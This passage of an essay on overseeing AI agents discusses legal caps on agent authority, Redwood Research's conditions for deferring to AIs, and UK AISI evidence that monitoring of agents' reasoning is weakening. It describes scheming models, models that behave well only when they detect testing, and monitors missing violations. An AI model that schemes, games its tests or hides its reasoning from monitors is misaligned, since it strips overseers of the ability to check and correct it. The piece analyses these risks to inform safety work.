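Suppose the instrument lets a purchasing agent spend up to $200 per order and $1,000 per day. Even if the overseer approves everything, the company can lose at most $1,000 a day on purchases. If the overseer could grant exceptions, there would be no such limit. In Claude Code, the classifier similarly can't override a user's written deny rule. But for many other commands, the classifier's approval replaces the user's, so a mistaken approval gives the agent permission it would not otherwise have had.

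Legal responsibility may also answer the question of motive, because a fine matters to the company using a model, though not to the model itself. Blycha and colleagues argue that harm from agents exceeding their instructions is now foreseeable, so a responsible director couldn't approve an agent without measures to limit and revoke its authority. It is still unsettled whether companies should be liable even when they have taken reasonable care. Blycha and colleagues warn that such a rule would discourage companies from using agents unless they had a practical way to manage and insure the risk.

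The weakness is that much of the harm happens within the limits. An agent that cleans up branches needs permission to delete them, and with that permission it can delete the wrong ones. To prevent this, the instrument would have to list the branches the agent may delete, and whoever wrote that list would already have done most of the agent's work. No legal instrument can enforce a limit that nobody has written into it, such as the unstated limits in Yang and colleagues' tests.

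Restrictions can still limit the damage from mistakes without identifying the right action in each case. They can cap total spending, require a backup before any deletion, and expire after a day. A person can grant an exception when the agent needs one, but if it needs them too often, people will start approving them automatically, as they do with permission prompts. Narrowing can also cause harm, for example when an overseer blocks an urgent security repair. Blycha and colleagues list a formal threat model and empirical validation as open questions, so the case for the architecture so far rests on argument alone.

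### Deference that a model has to earn

Legal limits keep people in charge of every increase in an agent's authority, but this gets harder to sustain as agents do more work than people can follow. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, asks what would have to be true before people could stop checking most of that work. In the handover it describes, AIs would do almost all the work of building and aligning their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. People would still decide long-term questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth, and the AIs would have to remain *corrigible*, meaning open to correction by a designated group of people.

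Redwood considers this mainly for an emergency in which developers have little time. It calls the risks of a rushed handover huge and would much prefer more time for safety work.

The most basic condition is that the AIs aren't *scheming*, or secretly working against the people who rely on them. They must also do good work on tasks that people can't check well, such as deciding whether a plan for aligning a new model is sound. This takes good judgement as well as good intentions, and Redwood suggests that matching the judgement of top human experts is a reasonable target. The AIs have to maintain both through work equivalent to decades of human labour.

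The AIs don't have to be perfect at the start if they can make the next generation better. Redwood calls this situation the "Basin of Good Deference". In an invented example, the first handover has a 2% chance of going disastrously wrong. If each later handover has the same risk, the chance of a disaster within ten handovers is about 18%. If each generation instead halves the risk of the next handover, the total risk stays below 4% however many handovers there are. Redwood is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but unsure how hard it is to reach. It guesses that, after a good start, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only a modest lead over rival projects, such as a month.

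Redwood's plan for testing starts with anything that could make the tests misleading. Besides scheming, this includes tampered training data, attackers who take over a model after testing, and models that behave differently because they can tell they are being tested. Developers would then test the AIs' abilities and alignment by observing their behaviour. They would use the results to improve the models, taking care not to produce models that are only good at passing tests.

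The tests have to show that good behaviour on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't. Developers could, for example, keep a field where they know the answers out of training, then see whether the model's judgement is still good there. A success would be encouraging, but the model's judgement would still have to carry over to questions that nobody can answer yet.

The plan therefore leaves out the hardest part. Redwood says it mostly assumes someone has separately dealt with scheming and other problems that would make the tests misleading. Without that assumption, good test results could come from a trustworthy model or from one that behaves well only in tests. Hurwicz quotes Plato's character Glaucon, who thought it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Full deference requires AIs that need no guard, and the tests alone can't show that any model is one of them.

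Redwood replies in part that deference can be gradual. People might hand over one kind of research while still making strategic decisions themselves and using other safeguards. Redwood also recommends deferring to AIs only slightly more capable than the work requires, because it expects weaker models to be less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. It expects even these models to work much faster than people, so waiting for more capable ones would save little time.

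The other part of the reply is that refusing to defer has risks too. If rival projects are about to build dangerous systems, an uncertain handover may be better than the alternatives, and Redwood would defer only if the developers' best guess was that it is better. This could justify deference in an emergency, but it gives much less support to a company that wants to stop checking its coding agent, since the company can usually wait.

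### When there is less to read

Testing for scheming may get harder, because much of today's oversight depends on what a model writes down. Developers typically use one advanced AI agent to monitor another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The monitor reads the other agent's actions and written reasoning. AISI's pre-release tests of models indicate that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

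If an agent's reasoning text stopped revealing anything useful, every overseer that reads it would be affected. Suppose one monitor reads the agent's actions, another reads its reasoning, and each independently misses 20% of violations. Together they miss 4%. Without useful reasoning text, the second monitor adds nothing and the joint miss rate rises to 20%, even though neither monitor has changed.

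Planted violations could reveal such a decline if developers repeated them with every new model. They could tell the model to attempt a harmless imitation of a violation, as with Friday's secret instruction to shirk, and see whether the monitors notice. Fixed limits on authority would be less affected, because a spending cap works whether or not anyone can read the agent's reasoning. Earned deference is the most exposed of the four proposals, because developers who put off the decision until their models are more capable may have less evidence when they make it.
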